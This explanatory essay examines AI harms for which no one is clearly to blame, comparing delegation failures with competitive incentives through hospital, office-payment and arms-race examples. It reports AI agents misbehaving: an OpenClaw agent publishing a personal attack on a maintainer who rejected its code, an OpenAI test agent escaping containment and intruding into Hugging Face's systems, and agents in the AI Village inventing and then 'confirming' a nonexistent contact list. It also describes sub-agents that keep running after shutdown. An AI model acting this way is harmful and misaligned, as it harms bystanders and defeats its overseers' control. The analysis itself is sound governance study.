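# AI harms with no one to blame: failures of delegation or products of incentives?

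## When is no one to blame for harm done by AI?

Writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) have usually divided them into misuse and accidents. Misuse is when a person intentionally uses an AI system to do harm, against the wishes of the company that built it. For example, a hacker might use a chatbot to plan a break-in at a water utility. An accident is when an AI system causes harm that nobody intended by doing something its makers and users did not want. For example, software that runs a power grid might burn out a line because its data didn't show that the line needed repair.

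Some harms occur even though nobody intends them and no AI malfunctions. Suppose fifty hospitals let AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks without a person approving each step, buy their drugs. A rumour of a shortage spreads, and every agent doubles its hospital's order, as the hospital would want. Small clinics that order only what they need then run short, and some of their patients go untreated. If one hospital had held back, the orders from the other forty-nine would still have emptied the warehouse.

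In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call harms of this kind structural. They define structural risks as harms that arise among several people, organisations or AI systems, and that no change in one person's behaviour, one system's aims or one system's safety controls would have prevented. They set these risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, and often new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot supply. The idea goes back at least to a 2019 essay in which Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe asked for a "structural perspective" on AI risk alongside the accident and misuse perspectives.

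### What blame requires

Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it and their action was faulty. The law grades fault by whether a person intended the harm, recklessly went ahead after seeing the danger, or negligently missed a danger that a careful person would have seen. Fault short of intent therefore depends on what the person knew or ought to have known. Blame also requires some power over the outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident that she could not have avoided by acting differently.

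*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) defines that last condition precisely. A party could have prevented the harm if some action open to it would have guaranteed prevention, whatever everybody else did. The paper's examples distinguish things that ordinary talk treats as the same.

In one example, two factories stand on a river, and the fish die because both pollute it. Either factory could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible and each can blame the other. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility. In another example, a dance team of one woman and two men must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Each dancer picks red, white or blue without asking the others, all three colours turn up, and the judges disqualify the team. No dancer could have guaranteed a match by choosing differently,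 so there is a gap in responsibility for the disqualification.

A change in procedure sometimes closes the gap. If the woman dresses last and sees what the men are wearing, she can always match one of them, so a failure is hers alone. But in many US states, a condemned prisoner lives only if the clemency board and the governor both agree to mercy. If both refuse, neither could have saved him alone, and changing who decides first does not close the gap. Jiang and Naumov also prove that checking a set of decision rules for gaps is computationally hard, even when each party acts just once and in a fixed order, so the designer of a large system cannot count on finding every gap in advance.

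Being able to prevent a harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy either. Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so on this definition only the uncle could have prevented the crash, by driving on. But he was not to blame, because he was the one obeying the law.

### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Computers made blame hard to assign long before AI agents. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability, which Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied to machine learning. The first is "many hands," where dozens of people each contribute a piece, so it is hard to tell who caused the harm. Calling errors "bugs" hides fault, because people accept them as a normal part of software. People also blame the computer, which cannot be held accountable, and companies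 disclaim liability for the software they own and sell.

AI agents introduce new kinds of contributors to a harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) lists what may influence a single action: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, text the model itself produced, tool outputs, and messages from other agents. When one agent's output triggers another agent, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that nobody can clearly attribute it under current designs.

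When many hands contribute to a harm, the main difficulty is telling who caused it. The "responsibility gap", a term the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced in 2004, is about foresight and control. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe the ordinary rule that Matthias thought was breaking down. If a car works as specified, the driver is responsible for a crash, but if the brakes were badly fitted, the manufacturer is. Neither case covers a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias as saying that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them. Leibo and colleagues add a harder case, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies.

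Philosophers disagree about how many of these gaps are real. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that the only candidates for responsibility for an autonomous system's act are its developers, its user and the system itself, and that none of them can properly be held responsible. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses Sven Nyholm's reply that these systems act in partnership with the people who design and supervise them, so users and developers are responsible after all. The law can hold a firm liable without identifying the guilty employee, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes something similar for groups of agents. Such liability settles who pays and may well get victims compensated, but it leaves open whether anyone did wrong.

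Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) also prove, in *The Accountability Horizon*, that responsibility gaps are sometimes unavoidable. They set four rules for dividing responsibility: no one bears a share without having contributed to the outcome, no share exceeds what its bearer could foresee, at least one share is more than trivial, and the shares add up to the whole. They then score each AI agent between 0 and 1 by multiplying how far it acts outside human approval by how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. If people and agents influence one another in a loop of *n* members, and every agent scores above 1 − 1/*n*, no division of responsibility can satisfy all four rules.

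A rough reconstruction of the limit starts by assuming that a score of *s* means each member can foresee at most 1 − *s* of the outcome. Then *n* members together cover at most *n*(1 − *s*), which is less than the whole once *s* exceeds 1 − 1/*n*. For one doctor and one agent, the limit is a half. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that the proof needs the rule that the shares must add up to the whole. Anyone who thinks that part of a harm can be bad luck will reject that rule, and without it the impossibility no longer follows.

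### Critch and Russell's decision tree

In *TASRA* (2023), the Berkeley computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell classify AI risks that could harm a whole society. The first question in their decision tree is whether any unified group, such as a company, an army or a social movement, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If so, the later questions concern what the group expected and wanted. Its product may have had a far bigger effect than it expected, or a worse one. The group may have foreseen the harm and accepted it for profit or influence, or it may have been a criminal group or a state that intended the harm.

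If there is no such group, the harm belongs to their Type 1, which they, like Jiang and Naumov, call diffusion of responsibility. They use the term differently, because in Type 1 no one is uniquely accountable, whereas each of the two factories could have saved the fish. Their real example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes, before people stepped in and reversed the damage.

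They also tell invented stories, including one about a "production web" of automated companies. In a smaller, more believable story, employers use a free prediction tool to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. People who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same tool to choose whom to investigate, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and the new arrests feed back into the predictions. Every user has a sensible reason to consult the tool, and no single user is responsible for the loop.

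The tree's weakness is that its first question is about who *made* the technology. If a single company had sold all fifty hospitals their purchasing agents, there would be a unified creator, and the drug shortage would fall under a different branch even though its mechanism would be the same.

### The "No One to Blame" framework

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues made a more detailed attempt in *No One to Blame* (August 2026). They start from the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. They ask when that relationship is impossible however hard people try, and identify 20 conditions in nine categories from 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals.

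| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Teams, suppliers and chains of sub-agents dilute responsibility, or a dominant firm is out of reach |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue, fine or jail whatever acted |
| Regulatory gap | The rules are unclear, or the people building systems have never heard of them |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain an output or trace it to its source |
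| Moral incapacity | The system cannot understand or feel a consequence |
| Temporal rationalization | The system outpaces human oversight, or oversight decays over time |
| Accountability displacement | Firms deflect blame, users defer to the machine or treat it as a person, or the person in charge lacks authority |
| Ideological rationalization | Firms present AI as inevitable or too complex to govern |
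| Economic-driven prioritization | Speed and profit come before accountability |

Some of these conditions are easier to change than others. A company can end confusion among its teams by naming someone responsible. Curbing the pursuit of profit would take new rules, which the firms that benefit will resist. No reform will make software feel remorse, so the most a government can do about that is make a human being liable or restrict the system's use.

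Nguyen and colleagues tested their 20 questions on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and found 17 of the conditions. In the main incident they describe, a volunteer who maintains a popular programming library rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted, and the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-sounding name, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

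Seventeen out of twenty is high, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw is an extreme case, calling it the most autonomous agent on public record. The larger problem is that their framework measures whether anyone can be held accountable, not whether anyone did wrong. They say the missing operator could have prevented the attack, which suggests that someone is to blame but in hiding.

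### The negligence objection

The AI researcher David Krueger (2023) bluntly defends the suspicion that someone is usually to blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a forum post about risks to humanity's survival, he complains that the word "accident" excuses developers who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He finds "misuse" no better, because hardly anyone wants to destroy the world. In his view, most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everybody in return for a large gain to themselves. Taken further, his complaint becomes an objection to the whole idea of harms with no one to blame, since "no culprit" may only mean that no one has looked hard enough.

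Much of the discussion under the post was about terminology. Steven Byrnes pointed out that people get blamed for accidents all the time, and that the official inquiry into the Three Mile Island nuclear accident assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, later lead author on the DeepMind paper, thought Krueger had it backwards. In his view, people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that nobody was at fault. Krueger granted that this was a good point. He worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers need only be more careful, when incentives push them to be less careful. The commenter Dagon came closest to the question of this section, allowing that there may be cases in which no single actor is negligent.

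A recent incident gives the objection some force. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The intrusion involved roughly 17,600 actions over several days, and no human directed each step. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) still rejects the idea that the model "went rogue". OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced exploitation, had weakened its tendency to refuse such work, and had relied on containment that failed.

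Even in the example of the invented hospitals, someone may be to blame. A drug wholesaler could have capped every order, and should have if such rushes had happened before. But if the rush is the first of its kind, or if a dozen wholesalers compete and a buyer turned away by one goes to the next, there may be no single party whose carelessness made the difference.

### A working test

DeepMind's definition of structural risk provides a test for telling these cases apart, which is whether the harm would have remained if any one actor had behaved well. Applying it means imagining each actor in turn, including regulators and suppliers, acting as a careful party in its position would have, while everyone else acts as they did. If the harm disappears in any of these imagined cases, that actor is a candidate for blame, and if it remains in all of them, the risk is structural. Shah and colleagues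 add elsewhere that the cause of a structural risk must build up slowly enough to leave time for a response, but the test omits this condition because it would exclude the flash crash.

People can still be at fault when a harm is structural. If the clemency board and the governor both refuse mercy without reading the file, both are careless, even though diligence by only one of them would not have saved the prisoner.

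Economics and game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on one another, have terms for describing such cases. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal, so each hospital is the principal of its purchasing agent. Suppose the wholesaler has 6,000 doses a month, each of the fifty hospitals needs 100, and the clinics need 500 between them. Total demand is 5,500, so there is enough for all. When the fifty agents double their orders, demand rises to 10,500, and the wholesaler can fill only 57% of each order. Every hospital receives 114 doses, and the clinics receive 286 of their 500. If one hospital then returns to its normal order, it receives only 58 of the 100 doses it needs, while the clinics' total rises to just 288. For the clinics to receive all 500 doses, 45 hospitals would have to return to their normal orders together.

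The clinics' shortage is an externality, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The rush is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no hospital would gain by changing its order alone. The calm state, in which every hospital orders 100, is also an equilibrium, and the rumour moves the hospitals from calm to rush. Once the rush starts, they face a collective action problem. Each hospital's best choice is to double its order, but when they all do so, they pay for doses they do not need and the clinics run short.

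On the delegation account, harm with no one to blame arises from how people hand tasks to AI systems and how much understanding and control they keep. This applies whether one person uses one system or many people use many. Supporters of this account would point out that the fifty agents all acted on the same rumour before any manager noticed. On the incentive account, competition, insecurity and market pressure cause such harm by pushing even careful actors into risky choices. Its supporters would reply that fifty human buyers, afraid of running out, would have doubled their orders too.

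## How does handing tasks to AI produce harm that no one chose?

Most of the delegation account's vocabulary comes from *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020), a long report on how computer science research might raise or lower the chance that AI causes human extinction. Critch and Krueger describe every interaction between people and AI as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more AI systems. They chose this framing so that their argument would not depend on what future AI will look like or whether it will have aims of its own. It also keeps attention on the people, who in Critch and Krueger's view remain accountable for the systems they delegate to.

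Delegation can be classified by the number of people and the number of AI systems involved, with people listed first. One person using one system is single/single delegation. One person using several systems is single/multi, several people sharing one system is multi/single, and several people using several systems is multi/multi. In this scheme, an institution counts as one person if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one. Programs count as separate systems if they run on separate machines, physical or virtual, and exchange far less information with one another than each handles internally.

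Delegation goes well only if people keep three abilities. Comprehension means understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction means conveying to the system what it should do. Control means keeping or regaining hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down or taking it apart. Critch and Krueger treat shutdown separately from instruction, even though it could be called one, because it overrides every other instruction.

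### One office task, delegated four ways

These terms come from a report about extinction, but they also apply to harms as small as an unpaid bill. Suppose Maya manages a furniture maker's office and has to pay the company's suppliers.

Maya starts with a single agent that reads each bill, checks it against an order and pays it. She can read the agent's log, tell it to pay only bills that match an order, and cut off its access to the bank. If it pays a fake bill, either Maya gave it a careless instruction or the agent's vendor sold her a faulty product.

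The company then replaces this agent with three: one to read the bills, one to match them with orders and one to pay. Comprehension weakens, because each agent's log may look sensible even when the mistake lies in a misunderstanding between agents. Control weakens too, because if Maya switches off the matching agent, the paying agent may carry on without any check. Critch and Krueger compare this to a pilot's take-off, which is normally safe but would be very dangerous if the air traffic controllers had all gone on strike. Their report names the problems of one person controlling several systems, but none of its 29 research directions addresses them. Maya's company is still plainly responsible for the payments, but it may not be able to tell which agent, and so which vendor, made the mistake.

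Suppose the company goes back to one agent but lets the heads of finance and production direct it alongside Maya. Understanding the agent is hardly more difficult, since an explanation that works for one of them works for all three, but instructing it is harder. The head of finance wants every bill paid as late as the contract allows, while the head of production wants to keep the timber merchant happy. The agent has to guess what the three would agree on if they discussed it further. They also have to settle who can switch it off. If all three must consent, a fault continues while they argue, and if any one of them can do it alone, the agent may be off too often to be useful. When the merchant stops dealing with the company over a late payment, each of them can say that their own instruction was reasonable.

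Finally, the company's agents start to deal directly with the agents of the timber merchant and a haulier. This weakens all three of Maya's abilities at once. She cannot inspect the merchant's agent, because it holds the merchant's business secrets, and she can instruct and switch off only her own agents.

One morning the merchant moves to a new bank, and its agent sends out the new account number. Maya's agent holds the next payment until a person confirms the number, as a careful clerk would. The merchant's agent treats the missing payment as a sign of trouble and demands cash in advance. The haulier's agent sees the demand and cancels its lorries. An hour after the notice, a healthy company has no timber on the way, and thirty workers go home without a day's pay.

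None of the firms wanted this, and none was trying to get ahead of the others. Maya would have been careless not to phone the merchant if the exchange had taken a week, but it was over within an hour, before she had any reason to think that anything was wrong. The merchant could have told its agent to wait a day before demanding cash, but it probably wouldn't have thought of that without having seen such a chain of events before. Each party is less to blame because nobody had both the knowledge and the power to stop the harm in time.

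### Why one user and one system become many

Maya could have stayed with her first agent, but Critch and Krueger doubt that society can do the same. Once a powerful system works well for one user, outsiders want a share in controlling it. Its creators may disagree about how to use it, especially if they hadn't fully expected it to work. They can make money by selling copies, and other research groups that see what it can do will try to build their own.

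Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis is that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to one powerful system, there will probably be incentives to share control of it among more people and to build more systems like it. A safety technique that makes one agent reliable for one user may therefore lead to a world of many agents and many users, where that technique is no longer enough.

The thesis is itself a claim about incentives. On this view, people copy and share AI systems for money, influence and curiosity, and delegation explains what then goes wrong among the copies. Someone who holds the incentive account could agree with all of this and say it proves their point.

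Critch and Krueger give reasons for both optimism and pessimism about whether the many users will cope, without choosing between them. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a reason for optimism, because governments agreed to stop making the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their reasons for pessimism include the flash crash of 2010 and the First World War, when armies had machine guns and mustard gas before their generals had worked out how to fight with them. Critch and Krueger conclude only that it would be wise to study multi/multi delegation before the world urgently needs the answers.

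So far, the thesis has come true more clearly for the number of agents than for the connections among them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) consulted online marketplaces, insurers, banks and AI start-ups while preparing *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. Many of these organisations had several agents, but few had deliberately linked them. In customer service, one agent typically passed the whole case to another and stopped working on it, which left little room for misunderstanding.

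Coding tools are an exception, because they already start teams of worker agents. Agents also become linked without anyone planning it. Two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar, or a customer may send an agent to talk to a company's chatbot. The company still thinks it runs a single agent for human customers, but it is now in a multi/multi arrangement.

### How an order changes on its way down a chain

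*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind with no experiments, describes what may happen when AI agents hand work to further agents. It borrows heavily from research on human organisations, including the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that an employee carries out without thinking about them. For an AI model, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with anything that doesn't cross them. If one agent passes a task to another, which passes it to a third, a slight misunderstanding can reach the last agent because none of them checks whether the order still makes sense.

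The more often an order is handed over, the more likely its meaning is to change. Suppose each handover preserves the meaning 98% of the time, errors are independent and no later agent repairs them. The order then has an 82% chance of being intact after ten handovers and a 67% chance after twenty. Real chains will do better if later agents catch mistakes, but some evidence suggests they seldom do. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Barrak in which a team of three agents planned, carried out and criticised a task. A bad plan was the best single predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

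Free text makes such errors more likely. In an invented example from Reid and colleagues, a contractor asks a company's chatbot to book a flight and hotel for a conference in Sydney. The chatbot sends the booking agent a summary that is accurate but leaves out where the contractor is flying from and which class of ticket to buy. The booking agent assumes, as is usually right, that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with a box for the departure airport would have exposed the omission, which is easy to miss in a summary that reads well without it.

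Mistakes about permission can arise in the same way. Maya's company may have forbidden the agent that reads bills to make payments. If that agent asks the paying agent to send the money, the paying agent may treat the request as an approved order and comply. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, which predates AI agents. Reid and colleagues think language models are especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. They also describe a control failure in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but the agents it started keep running.

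Agents may also make the same mistake at the same time. Reid and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 language models and found that when two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some of that agreement could be chance if the questions allowed only a few answers. Still, the finding supports the delegation account against the claim that fifty human buyers would have hoarded drugs just as fifty agents did. Human buyers would hear the rumour at different times and some would doubt it, whereas fifty agents built on similar models may all treat it as true within the same minute.

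In 2025, an error spread among AI agents with no commercial rivalry to drive it. Four agents were organising an event together in the AI Village, a public experiment run by the group AI Digest. One of them, OpenAI's o3, referred to a contact list of 93 people that did not exist. When o3 asked another agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, to look up the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. Every agent that later found the file treated it as proof that the list was real. According to Reid and colleagues, the four agents searched for the list for four days, although people kept telling them it did not exist.

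The agents came from different companies, so a shared model cannot be the whole explanation. The case is weaker as an example of harm without a culprit, because the damage was little more than wasted time and clearly started with something one agent made up.

### Who can still see what happened

When a chain of delegation fails, the person at the top may be unable to find out what happened further down. Suppose a company hires agent A, which hires agent B, which hires agent C. Tomašev and colleagues point out that A has no contract with C and may have no right to inspect its work. B may even want to hide who its supplier is. The practical solution is for B to check C's work and send A a signed report, so A monitors how well B monitors. Liability can follow the same route, with A claiming its losses from B, and B from C. Human subcontractors have long worked this way, so a long chain need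 not leave a gap in liability if every link has a contract. But Tomašev and colleagues fear an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, because nobody can reasonably expect an ordinary user to audit a distant sub-agent.

Even inside one company, the record of a single task may be split across several agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator might not find the cause of a failure. The record may be incomplete, or it may be complete but so tangled that the decisive step is hard to pick out. In the third case, which they call diffuse causation, there is no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Better record-keeping would help in the first two cases, where someone may well be at fault but hard to find. In the third, even a perfect log would only confirm that no step was decisive. Only diffuse causation produces the kind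 of harm that DeepMind's definition of structural risk describes.

People are supposed to catch what the agents miss, but agents can act faster than anyone can review. According to Reid and colleagues, reviewers under this load come to trust the output too much, then approve requests by reflex, and in time may lose the skill to judge them. Tomašev and colleagues add that an organisation may keep a person in the chain mainly to take on the liability. That person would then be blamed for a result they had no real control over.

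La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026), in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, tried to map such risks across ordinary jobs. They took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to generate up to five scenarios per task in which an agent could cause trouble. The model also labelled each of the resulting 8,356 scenarios by severity and by whether the agent replaced a worker or assisted one. Forty-five workers then each rated ten scenarios from their own occupation, and gave them an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility.

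The largest group of scenarios (30.6%) involved mistaken actions, such as an agent misreading data or giving bad advice. In about 70% of these, a person was working alongside the agent and could in principle have caught the mistake. The next largest group (21.3%) involved the erosion of people's abilities. Most of that group, representing 17% of all scenarios, involved workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. Nearly all of the erosion occurred where the agent assisted a worker, which many people consider the safer arrangement. The model rated 79% of the erosion scenarios as having only limited severity.

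These percentages describe hypothetical scenarios that one language model generated, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as rates in real workplaces. The design also favours the delegation account, because a model prompted for what might go wrong in a nurse's or an accountant's task is unlikely to produce an arms race. None of the 8,356 scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks. The study does support the claim that workers find it believable that a person could remain formally in charge but stop checking the AI's work.

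### Races, one causal step upstream

Critch and Krueger, who introduced the vocabulary of delegation, also discuss competition in their report. They sort the dangers into two tiers by how close they are to extinction. Tier 1 contains events that would lead directly to extinction, in which an AI technology that humanity can neither stop nor survive comes into use. Tier 2 contains social conditions that make such events more likely.

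They divide Tier 1 by asking a series of questions about the developers. If no single team was primarily responsible for the technology, they call its development uncoordinated. If one team was responsible, it may have failed to see how powerful the system was, failed to see that its behaviour would be deadly, lost control of it through an accident or theft, or released it on purpose. Critch and Russell's later decision tree starts with much the same question about who made the technology.

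Their example of uncoordinated development involves two research groups. Group A runs a powerful AI system that lacks one crucial ability. Group B publishes an algorithm for its own reasons, and Group A's system finds it and uses it to gain that ability. Neither group alone built the dangerous system. Incentives contribute even to this type of catastrophe, which has the fewest culprits. Some members of both groups may have seen the danger coming, but each group had local incentives to carry on, as countries do when they burn coal despite knowing what their combined emissions will cause.

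The four Tier 2 conditions are unsafe development races, AI systems displacing people from the economy, people growing physically or mentally weaker through reliance on AI, and the breakdown of honest discussion about the danger. In a race, two teams compete for the wealth or power that a successful system would bring, and both move effort from safety to speed. Critch and Krueger argue that such races make every kind of Tier 1 event more likely. Hurried teams coordinate less, misjudge their own systems and neglect security, and a military group that is losing might deploy a dangerous system on purpose.

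A race therefore causes harm indirectly, by leading to a deployment that causes it. In most of these cases, the race makes people worse at understanding, instructing or controlling what they build. The exception is a deliberate release, where the developers may fully understand the danger.

Progress in delegation could also weaken competitive incentives. Critch and Krueger suggest that rivals would have less reason to race if they could easily share control of one system, for example because it took instructions from all of them. They call this arrangement multi/single delegation. They admit that companies might find it hard to reconcile with competition law, which exists partly to stop rivals from cooperating too closely.

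Critch went further on a podcast about the report. According to the show notes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, he thought extinction was most likely to come from externalities, as many AI systems and their owners compete in areas where commercial incentives do not ensure safety. This view is very close to the incentive account, though Critch is one of the two people who supplied the delegation account's terms.

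### What the delegation account predicts

Both accounts accept that competition matters, so they differ most clearly over what would happen if competition stayed the same. The delegation account predicts that harm with no one to blame would still become more common as people used more AI systems, chains of agents grew longer and the people in charge lost oversight. Misunderstandings can arise between any two agents, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of agents. Three agents form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and thirty form 435.

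The number of agents alone does not explain the harm, however. Critch and Krueger cite the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that we should expect catastrophic failures in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. They also cite research on "high reliability organisations", such as US air traffic control and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work at high capacity with very few serious failures. If an aircraft carrier can be safe despite its long chains of command and thousands of interacting parts, then size and complexity do harm only where they exceed people's ability to understand, instruct and control the system.

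That is a more plausible prediction, but it is harder to refute, because a supporter could say after any disaster that oversight must have been lost and after any success that it must have been kept. Avoiding this requires measuring oversight before the outcome is known. Reid and colleagues list several suitable measures. A company can record how many requests each reviewer approves per hour and how long they spend on each, and it can plant errors to see what share the reviewers catch. If the delegation account is right, harm should rise when the catch rate falls while competition and the agents' tasks stay the same. If harm stays level, that counts against the account.

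Ordinary markets will rarely allow such a clean test, because competition and delegation tend to rise together. A firm under pressure hands over more work with fewer checks, and Tomašev and colleagues themselves expect agents in a competitive market to skip expensive safety checks to win on price or speed. A rise in accidents would then be consistent with either failed delegation or competitive incentives.

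A more revealing test would keep the fifty hospitals and their purchasing agents but give them all one owner. If incentives cause the rush, it should largely disappear, because an owner who knows there are enough drugs for every hospital gains nothing by bidding against itself. The rush could still happen if delegation is the cause, since agents that cannot see one another's orders and have no manager watching may each react to the rumour by doubling their order.

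## How do competition and insecurity produce harm that no one chose?

Supporters of the incentive account look for ways to change the situation without changing the people in it, such as giving all fifty hospitals one owner while keeping the same purchasing agents and managers.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) called for a structural perspective on AI risk. It argued that sorting dangers into misuse and accidents captures only the last step before the harm, when the chain of causes is often much longer. On one reading of the First World War, which historians still debate, railways helped to bring it about even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all.

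Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask how AI changes people's situations and how those situations shape decisions about AI. For example, AI that could track hidden nuclear submarines might make even a peaceful government afraid to wait in a crisis. Situations shaped decisions about AI at Uber, where pressure to impress a new chief executive and keep up with competitors led engineers to switch off an emergency brake in a self-driving car. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set off the slide. They assume that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if one person or organisation behaved differently.

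In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone later warned against treating structural risk as a fixed category. Almost any risk has some structural causes, meaning incentives that make even competent and well-intentioned people more likely to do harm. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They prefer to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, and how much changing those incentives would reduce it compared with other measures.

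Their examples include harms in which AI itself does nothing wrong, such as monopolies that grow because AI makes large companies easier to coordinate. Others overlap with misuse. Researchers might publish a powerful language model to build their reputations, and propagandists might then use it to spread falsehoods. Clarke's later, simpler version is that things go wrong through bad intent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a mixture of all three.

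On this view, incentives can help cause a harm even when someone is plainly to blame for it. Incentives explain harms with no culprit only if they work through mechanisms so strong that one actor's restraint would not have helped. Writers on AI have proposed several different mechanisms of this kind.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of teams competing to create the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a random level of capability between 0 and a ceiling *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0, for no precautions, and 1, for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

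The ceiling *µ* determines how much skill matters. If it is high, the teams differ widely in capability and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The last variable is enmity, *e*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, so the teams do not care who wins when enmity is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when it is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team reduces its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cost is a greater risk that its own AI fails, which matters only if it wins, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

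*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

If the formula gives more than 1, every team takes full precautions. Either way, the result is a Nash equilibrium.

With a ceiling of 2 and an enmity of 1, the formula gives complete safety and no risk of disaster when there are two teams. With five teams, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. Starting from full precautions, one of the five teams that gives up one percentage point of safety adds half a point to its chance of winning and bears only a fifth of a point of extra risk. All five teams therefore cut safety. None of them gets ahead, since each still wins one time in five, and each team's expected payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.08.

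Suppose one of the five teams takes every precaution while the other four stay at 0.4. Its chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, but the risk of disaster falls only from 60% to 58%. This is close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by the avalanche. The team that wins and causes the disaster was still reckless, because it knew the odds. But if it had held back, another team would almost certainly have won and run the same risk. This resembles the case of the clemency board and the governor who both refuse mercy without reading the file.

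The most surprising result concerns information. For the same ceiling and enmity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that learns it is weak cuts safety to compensate. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team cuts safety if its nearest rival is close behind. At an enmity of 1, a team leading by 0.3 chooses a safety level of just 0.3.

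More teams do not always make things worse. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals than against one. Public information about capabilities can also be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little.

In this model, each team chooses once and cannot react to the others. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of it, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, the only equilibrium is a race. If it is high, the only equilibrium is restraint, with the leader pausing when it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate levels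 of risk, the firms may end up in either equilibrium.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, which seems to contradict the 2013 result. A firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a bigger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more tempting. The results differ because a team in a single race uses information to decide how much risk to take in order to win, while a firm in a long contest can also use it to respond when its rival cheats. Companies that release one AI model after another are probably closer to being in a long contest.

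### The security dilemma

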